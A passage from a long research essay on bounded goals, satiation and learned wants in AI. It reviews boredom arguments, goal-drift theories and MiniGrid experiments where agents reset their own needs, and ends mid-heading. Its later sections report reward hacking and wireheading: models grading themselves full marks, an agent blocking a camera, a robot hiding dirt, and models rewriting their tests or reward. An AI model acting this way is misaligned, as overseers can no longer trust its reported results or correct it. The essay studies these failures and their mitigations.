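| 4 | 10, 8.75 | 1.25 | 25, 15 | 10 |

By day 30, the second agent needs 155 a day. If $E$ is the expectation and $\eta$ is the fraction by which it adjusts, the adjusted rewards add up to

$$\sum_t (r_t - E_t) = \frac{E_{\text{end}} - E_{\text{start}}}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the total is twice the rise in expectation. If an agent always receives 10, its total can never exceed 20, however long it runs. To go higher, it must get used to receiving more than 10. An agent that is used to 20 a day and drops to 10 loses a total of 20 while it adjusts.

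A homeostatic reward has a ceiling because its set point stays fixed. Here the reference level rises with the agent's intake, so the total is limited only by how much the agent can get. The agents in the grid worlds couldn't escalate like this because food was always worth 1 point. A cleaning robot with this reward would get used to cleaning 100 metres of corridor a day and look for more corridors. To make it stop, the designer would have to let it habituate to the activity of cleaning as well as to the amount.

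### Whether boredom arises by itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that not every capable mind would eventually get bored with repetition, so designers might need to build boredom in. He points out that human boredom is selective. People don't tire of breathing, but they do tire of replaying the same level of a video game, even if the colour of its pixels changes slightly. He thinks people should want novelty at a middle level, between basic processes such as breathing and general ones such as learning from evidence. Someone who got bored with learning from evidence might decide to believe whatever they read on an internet forum.

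An efficient agent must balance exploring new options against using the best one it has found. Yudkowsky argues that this trade-off doesn't produce human boredom. An agent that wants only paperclips would spend some of its resources looking for better ways to make them. As improvements became rarer, it would search less, and eventually it would use the best method over and over. Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but they now value novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky's later essay *Value is Fragile* imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. Such a mind might spend the rest of time repeating a single perfected experience.

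Some readers of Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that human boredom is about learning, since many people happily play Mario Kart thousands of times or succeed in the same way year after year. This is a fair objection to his description of people, but it gives no reason to expect boredom in machines.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI could investigate its surroundings by calculating the value of information, without feeling curious. It could learn from experience that a strange squawk in the bathroom is always worth checking, and a discoloured patch of soil only when checking takes little effort. They compare offering such an AI the joy of discovery to offering a person a pill that makes opening car doors delightful, when the person already opens car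 doors whenever it is useful.

To discuss boredom, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It uses up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turns the rest into the best cheesecake it has found. The search uses a billionth of its resources, so it is worthwhile if it improves the average cheesecake by more than about a billionth. A second galaxy of experiments would be worthwhile only if the AI expected a similar further improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI will work like this, and they allow that language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

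The opposing view is that any efficient learner needs something like boredom. A learner with a lot left to discover does badly if it keeps trying the same thing, and the cheesecake eater can stop exploring only because it has nothing useful left to discover. An article in Scientific American supports this view by defining boredom by its function, which is to alert an agent that its situation isn't engaging enough and push it to do something else. A machine could be bored in this sense, and the article warns that bored machines will misbehave.

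Experiments by Dubey and colleagues partly support both sides. When the payoffs were fixed and the options differed clearly, a standard rule that favours rarely tried options earned 4,876 points, more than any agent with an aspiration level. It explored early and then mostly repeated the best choice, as Yudkowsky would expect. When the payoffs suddenly changed halfway through, the comparing agents did better from then on. An efficient agent in a world that keeps changing may therefore never settle into complete repetition.

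Even then, efficiency gives the agent a reason to get bored only with its methods. A paperclip maker in a changing world would keep trying new kinds of wire, new machines and new suppliers, all to make more paperclips. To restrain it, a designer would have to make it tire of paperclips themselves, and efficient exploration doesn't require that. Such boredom might not last, for the same reason Byrnes's lazy agent might not stay lazy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI built with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with a calculation that wastes less effort.

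## General AI whose wants are learned as human wants are

People start life with a fairly small set of needs and learn to want everything else, such as money or a doctorate. A general AI (a machine that could learn almost any task a person can) might do the same if its motivation system worked like a human one. Most of the checks described so far act on needs that a designer chose in advance, so such an AI could acquire wants that nothing restrains.

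### How people come to want money

Whatever reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself. A child who learns that coins buy sweets soon likes getting coins. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), cite a neuroscientist who calls the ability to acquire new rewards in this way a human "superpower", since it lets people learn that money is worth pursuing. They add that it leads people to pursue wealth, redecorating and stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry.

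A learned want can outlast the need it came from. Suppose a coin buys one meal, and a meal is worth 10 to a hungry agent and nothing to a full one. The agent can value a coin by predicting what it will do for the agent (a *model-based* estimate) or by storing the value that coins have had in the past (a *model-free* one). If it usually buys food when it is hungry, the stored value ends up near 10. After a large lunch, an agent that predicts will want another coin only for later meals, and will barely want one if it already has a year's supply. An agent that relies on the stored value will work for coins as hard as it did before lunch, even though satiation has removed its desire for food.

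Prediction doesn't fully solve this for money, because money can buy almost anything. As long as some need is below its set point, or might be in future, the agent has a reason to want more money.

### A project on brain-style AI

Seth Herd, a psychology and neuroscience researcher at the University of Colorado, set out to study how wants like these would change in a machine. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a grant of $98,400 for the project, which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Seth Herd*. Herd's team planned to put a model of the brain's motivation system in a very simple simulated environment and watch whether its motivations stayed stable as it learned. The team spent the first year on theory and planned to do computational work over the next two, according to the Institute's *AI Safety Research* page.

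The team doesn't appear to have published any results from those simulations, but it did publish two theoretical papers, both by Herd, Stephen Read, Randall O'Reilly and David Jilk. The first, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), argues that if engineers copy the brain's essential computations, it makes sense to predict the machine's behaviour by comparing it to a person. (*Neuromorphic* means modelled on the brain.) The paper gives a central place to social drives, which may help a mind develop and make it friendlier to people. According to a summary on the website Hugging Face, it also recommends human-like satiation to prevent extremes such as endless paperclip making. Satiating the built-in drives wouldn't be enough to prevent this if the machine had learned to want paperclips the way people learn to want money.

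*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) objects that a machine inspired by the brain could be less safe than an exact copy of a brain, because it might lack the copy's safeguards. Jilk has kept to the original idea, recommending in a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, that the whole machine be made human-like and brought up much like a child.

### Four ways for goals to change

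The second paper, the one from 2018, asks how an agent that starts with good goals could end up with bad ones.

*Motivation drift* is a change in what the agent wants. People learn to like mushrooms, switch political parties, and sometimes go from hating drugs to using them and back. A designer could prevent drift in an agent by fixing its goals in code and never letting anything else become a goal. The agent would then have to work out each time whether a coin, for example, serves those goals.

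*Representation drift* is a change in what the agent takes its goals to refer to. Someone who decides that cows count as pets will start protecting cows, although their feelings about pets have not changed. Fixed goals make this drift more dangerous, because the agent's behaviour then depends on a few definitions. Even a goal as simple as making diamonds could go wrong if the agent learned more physics and no longer thought of matter as atoms. Human happiness is much harder to define, and an agent told to promote it might treat people kindly at first but later conclude that giving them heroin works best.

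Herd and colleagues think learned wants protect people from the worst of this. A Christian who helps the poor to please God often keeps helping them after losing faith, because helping has become rewarding in itself. The stored value that kept the agent collecting coins after lunch is useful here because it preserves a good want after the original reason for it is gone.

In *motivation hacking*, an agent deliberately alters its own motivation system. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that puts a person in permanent ecstasy, with pauses long enough to eat and stay healthy. An agent that wants the largest total of future reward should accept it. An agent that judges the implant by its present goals should refuse, because the implant would make it stop pursuing them. But Herd and colleagues doubt that the second agent is as safe as it sounds. People have learned from other new pleasures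 that new pleasures are good, so an implant they have never tried can appeal to them even by their present standards.

In *representation hacking*, the agent alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem to be met. An agent that values fluffy rabbits might simulate them, which is easier than looking after real ones. Learned wants make this hard to avoid, because they extend to whatever resembles the original, and a simulation can resemble it very closely. The popularity of video games is weak evidence that people are susceptible to this too.

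| | Wants learned by association | Goals fixed in code |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | likely | prevented |
| Representation drift | much reduced | possibly catastrophic |
| Motivation hacking | a serious risk | lower risk, if the agent judges plans by its present goals |
| Representation hacking | hard to avoid | lower risk, if no simulation can satisfy the goals |

The agent in the right-hand column may also be too slow to compete with one that uses stored values, because it predicts the full consequences of every action and every line of thought. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses stored values to decide what to think about, but makes a full prediction before it acts, especially before it alters itself. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would leave the agent's thoughts open to the same drift.

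In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) expects some drift under any design. An agent that learns throughout a long life could lose its "factory settings" gradually or discard them on purpose, so Minai thinks people should expect no better behaviour from it than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

### Drugs that never wear off

Most people don't put drugs above everything else in their lives. One reason may be that human motivation can resist a direct route to pleasure. Another, which Herd and colleagues point out, is that existing drugs are poor at providing rewarding experiences over the long term. A machine that could modify its own reward system would have the equivalent of a drug without this limit.

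Whether a pleasure fades with repetition can make a very large difference. Suppose a drug gives a pleasure of 10 the first time and 10 per cent less with each further dose, while an ordinary day's activities give 2. The 17th dose gives about 1.9, less than the ordinary day. Some people continue anyway, because they can still want a drug when they enjoy it less. The total pleasure from all the doses, however many, stays below 100. A machine for which the effect stayed at 10 would get 10,000 from a thousand doses, and the ordinary day would never become the better choice.

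Human resistance to drugs is weak evidence that a machine with human-like wants would be safe. Part of that resistance comes from the way the body adapts to the drug, and a designer who copied only the motivation system could leave that adaptation out.

### Very many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, thinks a motivation system can be stable without fixed goals if it has enough parts. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore blames such stories on the assumption that the machine will have a few explicit goals and reason from them rigidly. In his alternative, *swarm relaxation*, very many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible.

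Loosemore gives no numbers, but suppose a machine has 1,000 constraints of equal weight. One favours people smiling, and others favour people seeing their friends, moving about freely and consenting to what the machine does to them. The drip might satisfy 50 constraints and violate 950, so the machine rejects it. If the machine then learns something that changes the meaning of ten constraints, each count changes by at most ten. Herd and colleagues compare this to a centre of gravity, which hardly moves when a few of the parts do.

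Loosemore also claims, more boldly, that even a rigid machine would repair itself. It would know that its reasoning can be wrong, so if its programmers objected to the drip, it would treat this as evidence of a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against this view, saying that a machine runs the code it has, and that understanding that its programmers meant something else doesn't give it a reason to do what they meant. If its code says to satisfy the programmers, it might rewire their brains. Loosemore replies that a machine instructed to check before acting would have to check before rewiring anyone. This is a fair point about one badly chosen example, but it doesn't answer the main objection. Similarly, people who learn that a liking for sweetness evolved to guide them towards nourishing food don't stop enjoying saccharin.

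That objection is less damaging to the 1,000 constraints themselves, because if they are good, the machine doesn't need to understand what its designers intended. But having many constraints protects against errors only when the errors are mostly independent, and many of these constraints could fail together. If the machine judges 700 of them by what people tell it, a drug that makes people agree with everything would satisfy all 700 at once.

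Loosemore cites the human population, then about seven billion, as evidence that the design works. But some people gamble away their savings, and people rarely have much more power than everyone around them. He doesn't specify the constraints for a machine or test any.

### Needs that are only briefly satisfied

In *Creating Complex Goals*, the psychologist Mark Muraven (2025) relies on conflict between needs to keep an agent balanced. He starts with infants, who need both to be near a caregiver and to explore. Neither need stays satisfied for long. An infant grows restless in the caregiver's arms, but soon after being put down it wants to be picked up again. It could switch back and forth like this without making progress.

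The infant resolves the conflict by finding something that partly serves both needs. It learns that a smile from across the room can stand in for being held, so it can explore while looking back now and then. Seeing the smile becomes a goal in its own right. Later conflicts produce more abstract goals, such as praise, good grades and acceptance by society. Muraven proposes building artificial agents that start with a few simple needs, including human approval, and develop in this way. Because the needs keep returning, he thinks such an agent would be very unlikely to pursue one goal to the exclusion of all others.

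The claim is true only if the neglected needs can become strong enough to take over. The grooming robot's hunger grew whenever it wasn't eating, but when the coat target was at its highest, hunger could never overtake grooming. Muraven doesn't say how strong the needs should be relative to one another.

The way the agent resolves conflict could also lead it to a single activity. Suppose it has needs for approval, competence and novelty, and each falls by 0.1 per step. An ordinary activity adds 0.3 to one of them, so the agent has to rotate among three activities to keep them all steady. If it discovers an activity that adds 0.1 to each, it can do only that indefinitely. Making ever more elaborate paperclips for an admiring audience might be such an activity. The agent's needs would still have some influence, because it would change its behaviour if the audience lost interest, but nothing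 would make it stop while the admiration lasted.

Muraven supports the claim by observing that even severely addicted people still seek company. He adds that they may seek it from others with the same addiction. In that case the need for company no longer competes with the drug, and may make the drug harder to give up.

Muraven expects the agents' development to be hard to predict and suggests that people could intervene if one goal became too dominant. He also wants many different agents, so that they restrain one another as members of a society do. One reader replied that competition between people also produces civil strife and war, and that humans might quickly lose their place in a society of advanced agents. Muraven's essay reports no simulations, although a version with three needs would be fairly easy to build.

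### Fixed drives and learned desires

Steven Byrnes, who criticised bounded goals earlier, has a more detailed account of where learned wants come from. In *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a much smaller part that doesn't, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He calls the smaller part the *steering subsystem*. It contains the innate drives and sends reward signals that train the rest. A squirrel's brain and a person's brain may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social success.

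The steering subsystem has no concept of debt, so nobody has an innate drive to get out of debt. People acquire that desire as their innate drives train a brain that has learned what debt is. The same learning method could produce very different wants in a machine with different drives. For example, a company could copy the brain's learning methods but replace the innate drives with a reward for increasing the company's bank balance. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require the human social drives, since some highly capable sociopaths seem to lack several of them.

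*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) examines how long this training should continue. Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief but no new desire, while enjoying a new hobby makes them want to do it again. A machine has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but its designers could stop or limit changes to its desires.

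Every reward has flaws, and further training brings the agent's desires closer to the reward, including its flaws. Suppose an agent gets 1 point whenever a person says they are pleased. Honest help earns the point eight times out of ten, so the agent comes to value it at 0.8. Threatening the person works every time, but the agent starts by valuing it at 0, and each attempt moves that value halfway to 1.

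| Threats tried | Value of threatening | Value of helping | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | help |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | help |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | help |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.8 | threaten |

If the designers stopped the changes after the second threat, the agent would go on helping. But Byrnes doesn't think a simple cut-off would work in general, because an agent may learn the bad lesson first. People get annoyed when they catch an agent misleading them, so "don't get caught" is an easier lesson to learn than "don't mislead".

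An agent could also limit its wants more selectively, by avoiding experiences that would give it a want it doesn't want to have. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. Such avoidance can prevent a desire from forming, whereas satiation and habituation can only weaken one that the agent already has. But it protects bad desires as well as good ones, since an agent with a harmful goal could avoid the experiences that would correct that goal.

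Too little training is also risky, because the agent's final desires may depend on the order in which it learned things. Byrnes is more concerned that concepts change as an agent learns. Suppose designers find the concept of human flourishing inside a machine, make it strongly desirable and then limit further changes. A new technology may later raise a question that the concept doesn't settle. A person could imagine the result and notice how they feel about it, but a machine without human social drives has no such reactions to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

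One commenter doubted that innate drives matter this much. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering without objecting, so much of modern compassion must come from culture and argument. If so, a machine could learn some of it from culture too. The example also suggests that human social drives are a weaker safeguard than Byrnes's plan needs.

### What Byrnes thinks people could build

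*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) outlines Byrnes's general plan for neuroscientists to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit those drives and install them in a machine. In his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says which drives he would now choose.

The first is *Sympathy Reward*, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Byrnes thinks this reward alone could lead a powerful machine to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. The second is *Approval Reward*, which works the same way when the friend is thinking about the agent. In people it develops into pride, a self-image and respect for what others want, and Byrnes hopes these would stop the machine from forcing happiness on anyone. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's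 pain or pick fights.

To build such an AI, programmers would first have to find its concepts of human emotions, perhaps by letting it watch many hours of video and then examining what it had learned. It would need face and voice detectors so that it used those concepts when dealing with people. Its thoughts about people's feelings would then trigger two rewards, sympathy and approval. Sympathy could develop from watching videos, but approval would require conversations with people who could judge the AI. Programmers could choose whose approval mattered to it.

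Byrnes restrains sympathy with a competing reward, whereas MicroPsi would use a need that can be filled. The result in Byrnes's design therefore depends on the balance between sympathy and the competing reward. He argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between should be useful. This makes a useful setting plausible but not certain, because a slight increase in sympathy could take the agent almost directly from ignoring suffering to forcing happiness on people. A small rise in the grooming robot's coat target had a similarly abrupt effect. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows the right setting for sympathy.

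Wanting approval is also dangerous, because a machine that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes would therefore try to make the machine proud of being honest, and thinks an innate dislike of confusion might help. Someone who loves wine may come to admire wine experts and then take pride in being one. Similarly, a machine that enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Its job would be to tell people what it thought about the dangers of advanced AI and let them decide what to do.

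In the notes, Byrnes also corrects his earlier view of training. He had linked kindness to pausing changes in desires, partly because people don't seem to unlearn compassion for friends who are out of sight. He now thinks that pausing alone produces things like phobias, such as a fear of spiders that persists however many harmless ones a person meets. He thinks compassion depends more on what the reward responds to. If a person's reward depends on believing that others are well, hurting them is unpleasant even if nobody will ever find out.

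Byrnes now leans towards letting the machine's desires keep changing, as people's do, and relying on its foresight to protect the values it cares about. He has no finished design, and he expects the plan to fail even though it is his favourite.

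## An agent that can reset its own needs

Herd and colleagues described agents that might hack their own motivation, but published no experiments on this. Metoyer tested a very simple case. The agents had a task and three needs, and some also had an action that set all three needs to zero. Because the reward for meeting needs had a ceiling, resetting them could never give as much reward as finishing the task. Even so, hardly any of the agents with the reset action learned the task.

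### Two tasks and three needs

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning programs. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because the reward is so rare, according to the official description, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. In both tasks, the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of squares and chooses among seven actions, such as turning left or picking something up.

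An agent that succeeds at step $t$ out of a possible $T$ gets a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, so finishing DoorKey in 17 steps gives 0.98. An agent that runs out of time gets no reward for the task.

Each need ranges from 0 (fully met) to 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. The need to explore falls by 0.1 when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode. The need to grasp falls to 0 when the agent picks something up, and the need to open falls to 0 when it opens a door. All three grow by a fixed amount at every step. In most of the runs described here, a fully met need would take either 160 or 40 steps to grow back to 1.

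The drive $D$ is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward is the fall in drive:

$$D = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

This is a homeostatic reward with every set point at zero. The drive starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. If we ignore growth, the first pick-up gives a reward of 0.25, the first open door gives 0.25, and five new views together give 0.25. An agent that does all of this has met its needs and received a total reward of 0.75.

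In some runs, Metoyer made the seventh action, which normally does nothing, set all three needs to zero. It left the key, the door and everything else unchanged. Taking this action at the start of an episode gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 in one step.

### The best route still reaches the goal

The rewards telescope, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs in one episode, however often it uses the reset. If it never reaches the goal, its total reward is also at most 0.75.

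A successful agent also gets the task reward. To find out how much that adds, Metoyer used a program to find the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task, then added up the rewards with a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives the results for DoorKey.

| What the agent does | Needs refill in 160 steps | Needs refill in 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never reaches the goal | at most 0.75 | at most 0.75 |
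| Takes the shortest route without resetting | at least 1.42 | at least 1.19 |
| Resets once or twice and takes the shortest route | at least 1.48 | at least 1.46 |

The best of these routes uses the reset only once or twice. Each reset takes a step, and reaching the goal one step later lowers the total by about 0.01. When needs refill in 160 steps, a need that has grown for 16 steps reaches 0.1, and clearing it adds 0.01, which is barely worth the delay. A second reset improved the total on 57 of the 200 layouts. When needs refill in 40 steps, the same need reaches 0.4 and clearing it adds 0.16, so a second reset improved the total on every layout.

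Metoyer also calculated the best possible behaviour exactly on a smaller grid, leaving out the need to explore. The reset raised the best total by only 0.012 at the slower rate and 0.048 at the faster one, so a perfect planner would do almost as well without it.

### What the agents did instead

All the agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. One of its settings, *advantage normalisation*, rescales the differences between actual and expected results within each small batch of experience. Each run lasted two million steps, and counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training.

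| Task | Steps for needs to refill | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, all runs | | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents with the reset picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their episodes usually lasted almost the full 640 steps. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, their drive averaged between 0.02 and 0.04. They received a reward of about 0.7 per episode, which is nearly the most their needs could provide but less than half of what the best routes to the goal yielded.

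These agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, whereas the rats of Olds and Milner pressed their lever constantly. An agent choosing completely at random would reset its needs on 14 per cent of steps. These agents did so on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs refilled slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when they refilled quickly. Metoyer calls the result wireheading, because most of the reward came from an action that altered the needs directly, but also describes it more carefully as a failure to learn the task.

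The logs support this. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically for the first time after about 27,000 steps. Of these, 77 still failed in the end. Seventy of them had never had much success to lose, while the other 7 had reached a success rate of 10 per cent over recent episodes and then lost at least half of it.

### Why an easy 0.7 might prevent learning

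Metoyer's explanation is that a random agent can easily meet its needs by resetting them, which it does about once every seven steps. At the slower rate of growth, a need reaches only about 0.04 in that time, so picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002 instead of 0.25. The reset therefore removes most of the reward that would have guided the agent to the key and the door.

The loss of guidance can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no reward for needs did better. With the task reward alone and normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey and all 20 solved KeyCorridor. If the reset only removed some guidance, agents that could use it should have done about as well as those with the task reward alone, so the reset seems to do some further harm.

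Metoyer suggests that when the algorithm rescales each batch, the frequent rewards for resetting compete with the rare reward for reaching the goal. This is plausible but untested. The runs without normalisation can't settle it, because none of the 20 agents with only the task reward learned DoorKey under that setting, so there was no baseline success that resetting could reduce.

### Charging for each reset

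In another experiment, Metoyer subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's reward every time it reset its needs. These DoorKey runs used the slower growth rate, with normalisation on.

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent resetting | Typical length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
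| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, a typical agent reset its needs 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, which still left it with a large net gain. With a penalty of 0.1, the same 27 resets would subtract 2.7, more than three times the maximum reward its needs could provide.

Metoyer predicted that a reset penalty of 0.1 would be too low and that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. All 20 did, although 7 of the agents still reset their needs at least once per episode. Agents that could reset also learned more slowly, succeeding in 60 per cent of episodes over the whole of training, compared with 90 per cent for agents that could not. On the small grid, the best policy no longer includes resetting once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, but Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the lowest one that works for PPO is unknown.

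A designer can penalize resets only if something outside the agent's control detects them. Blocking resets would then often be simpler, and the agents that couldn't reset their needs learned fastest. A penalty is more useful when the same action has a legitimate purpose. For example, a robot may sometimes have to recalibrate its battery gauge, and a small penalty would allow this while discouraging constant recalibration.

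### Picking up the key again and again

Metoyer separates resetting from *farming*, in which the agent repeats an action in the world to relieve the same need many times. For example, an agent can farm its need to grasp by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up. The agent does pick up the key each time, so the reward works as written, and a designer can prevent farming by changing the reward. When Metoyer rewarded each kind of event only once per episode, all 20 runs solved DoorKey and none farmed. That change wouldn't stop an agent from setting its needs to zero directly.

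Farming in DoorKey became more common as needs refilled faster. With normalisation on and no reset available, no run farmed when needs took 640 or 160 steps to refill, but 4, 9 and 18 out of 20 runs did when they took 60, 40 and 30 steps respectively. At 20 steps, nearly every run farmed, and picking up and dropping made up roughly half or more of those agents' actions.

The strategy was bad even by the agents' own reward. Their need to grasp stayed fairly low, but the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, and together the three reduced the agents' reward by 1.3 to 1.5 points per episode. A little repetition can make sense if the agent then goes on to the goal, which the farmers hardly ever did. When needs refilled in 20 steps, the best route Metoyer found included one extra drop and pick-up on 199 of 200 layouts, because it relieved a need on the way to the goal.

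In KeyCorridor, farming didn't last. Early in training, agents whose needs refilled fastest typically peaked at 28 pick-ups per episode, compared with about 6 for agents with only the task reward. By the end, nearly all picked up the key once or twice, and every run solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 runs would farm at that rate. The difference may be due to agents learning KeyCorridor quickly, which left them less time to settle into a habit.

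### Adjusting the algorithm

Advantage normalisation can make tiny rewards matter. Suppose three actions turn out 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 better than expected. Normalisation changes these to about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, the same values it would give for 1, 2 and 3. In a batch where the agent never reaches the goal, the small relief from picking up a key again can therefore strongly affect what it learns.

Turning normalisation off eliminated farming in DoorKey. Across three sizes of reward for needs, farming occurred in 27 of 60 runs with normalisation on and in none of 60 with it off. But agents with only the task reward needed normalisation to learn DoorKey at all, and agents with the reset failed either way. Metoyer doesn't recommend turning normalisation off.

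The ceiling on reward also mattered here. In another set of runs without normalisation, Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed reward for every pick-up and every door, with no limit on repeats. All 20 agents exploited this, making about 297 pick-ups per episode and earning around 77 points, compared with a maximum of 0.75 from the needs.

### How far the result reaches

Keramati and Gutkin's theorem and the arguments for bounded goals concern the behaviour that earns the most reward. Metoyer's agents had a bounded reward under which the best behaviour was to finish the task, but a standard algorithm didn't find it. So a designer who has proved that tampering doesn't earn the agent more reward still has to check what the agent learns.

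Metoyer's agents saw a small part of the grid and had no memory of the rest, so their failure doesn't imply that more capable agents would fail too. A better learner should learn to reset once or twice and then go to the goal, in which case the reset would do almost no harm. It would be useful to test whether an agent that has a memory, or one that plans ahead, does this.

The study also covers only two small worlds and one algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer didn't vary PPO's small bonus for random behaviour. Agents with only the task reward got the same bonus and often succeeded, so the bonus can't explain the failure by itself. But once an agent is getting nearly all the reward its needs can provide, even a small bonus might keep it acting at random. The reset was also available at every step, usually without a penalty, whereas a real system's internal settings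 might be much harder to reach. Metoyer calculated the rewards for the best routes only after the experiments, assuming an agent that could see the whole grid.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the main rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. The failures included a formula for predicting farming and the idea that agents start farming before they first find the goal. The predictions that the reset would displace the task held up in both worlds, so there is stronger evidence for the effect than for any explanation of it.

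Metoyer also wrongly expected needs that refill to speed up learning by making the agent hurry. Agents whose needs never refilled learned DoorKey about as quickly. When exploring was the only need, agents did worse than those with an ordinary reward for novelty. Much of the benefit of the three needs seems to have come from Metoyer's choice to make the agents want keys and doors, which was a large hint about the task.

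### Other experiments with tampering

In most recent experiments, tampering yields more reward than honest work, so a better learner would probably tamper more. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had language models do short tasks and grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, the models could maximise it by giving every answer full marks. On news summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside measure determined the reward. The models overrated their summaries less when they still graded themselves but the grade didn't affect the reward.

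Agents can also exploit sensors. In one of the grid worlds in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an agent was supposed to score with one block, but ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to obstruct a camera and score twice. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot rewarded according to a sensor that couldn't detect dirt under a rug. The robot covered two patches of dirt and put none in the bin.

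Osei then penalised the robot for hiding dirt, much as Metoyer penalised resets. The robot stopped using the rug and put two of the four patches in the bin. However, it had also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations during training, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The penalty was not enough when the robot had too few demonstrations to learn from.

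In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) also found that it mattered how much reward honest work earned. They tested two language models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. The models tried cheating, went back to solving the problems, and cheated again when honest solutions earned too little. With easier problems, one of the models stayed honest. Scarce reward alone doesn't explain Metoyer's results, though, because every agent with only the task reward solved KeyCorridor and every agent with the reset failed.

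These experiments were designed to make tampering easy, so they don't measure how often it would happen elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this point about a 2024 experiment on language models. After training on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, the models rewrote their own reward in less than 1 per cent of cases, but further training didn't eliminate the behaviour.

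The closest parallel to Metoyer's result is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), in which Çağatan and Zhao trained language models to play simple grid games described in text. In one game, a boat gets points for crossing arrows on a circular track. The larger models learned to go back and forth over a single arrow, which earned about 22 points, although completing laps would have earned about 50. As in DoorKey, the reward favoured the real task, but the models settled on an easier behaviour before they had discovered the real task. In another game, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.

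## Language models: holding a level, and satisfying wants they already have

Çağatan and Zhao trained their language models on the points in each game, but most language models start a task without training on it. Nobody gave them needs one at a time, either, as Bach did in MicroPsi. If they want anything, the want is a by-product of their general training. Satiation could still apply to them in two ways. A user can describe a need in words and ask the model to keep it at a target level. Or developers can look for a want that training has left in the model, such as a wish for high scores, and satisfy it so that it has less influence on the model's work.

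### Four simple tasks

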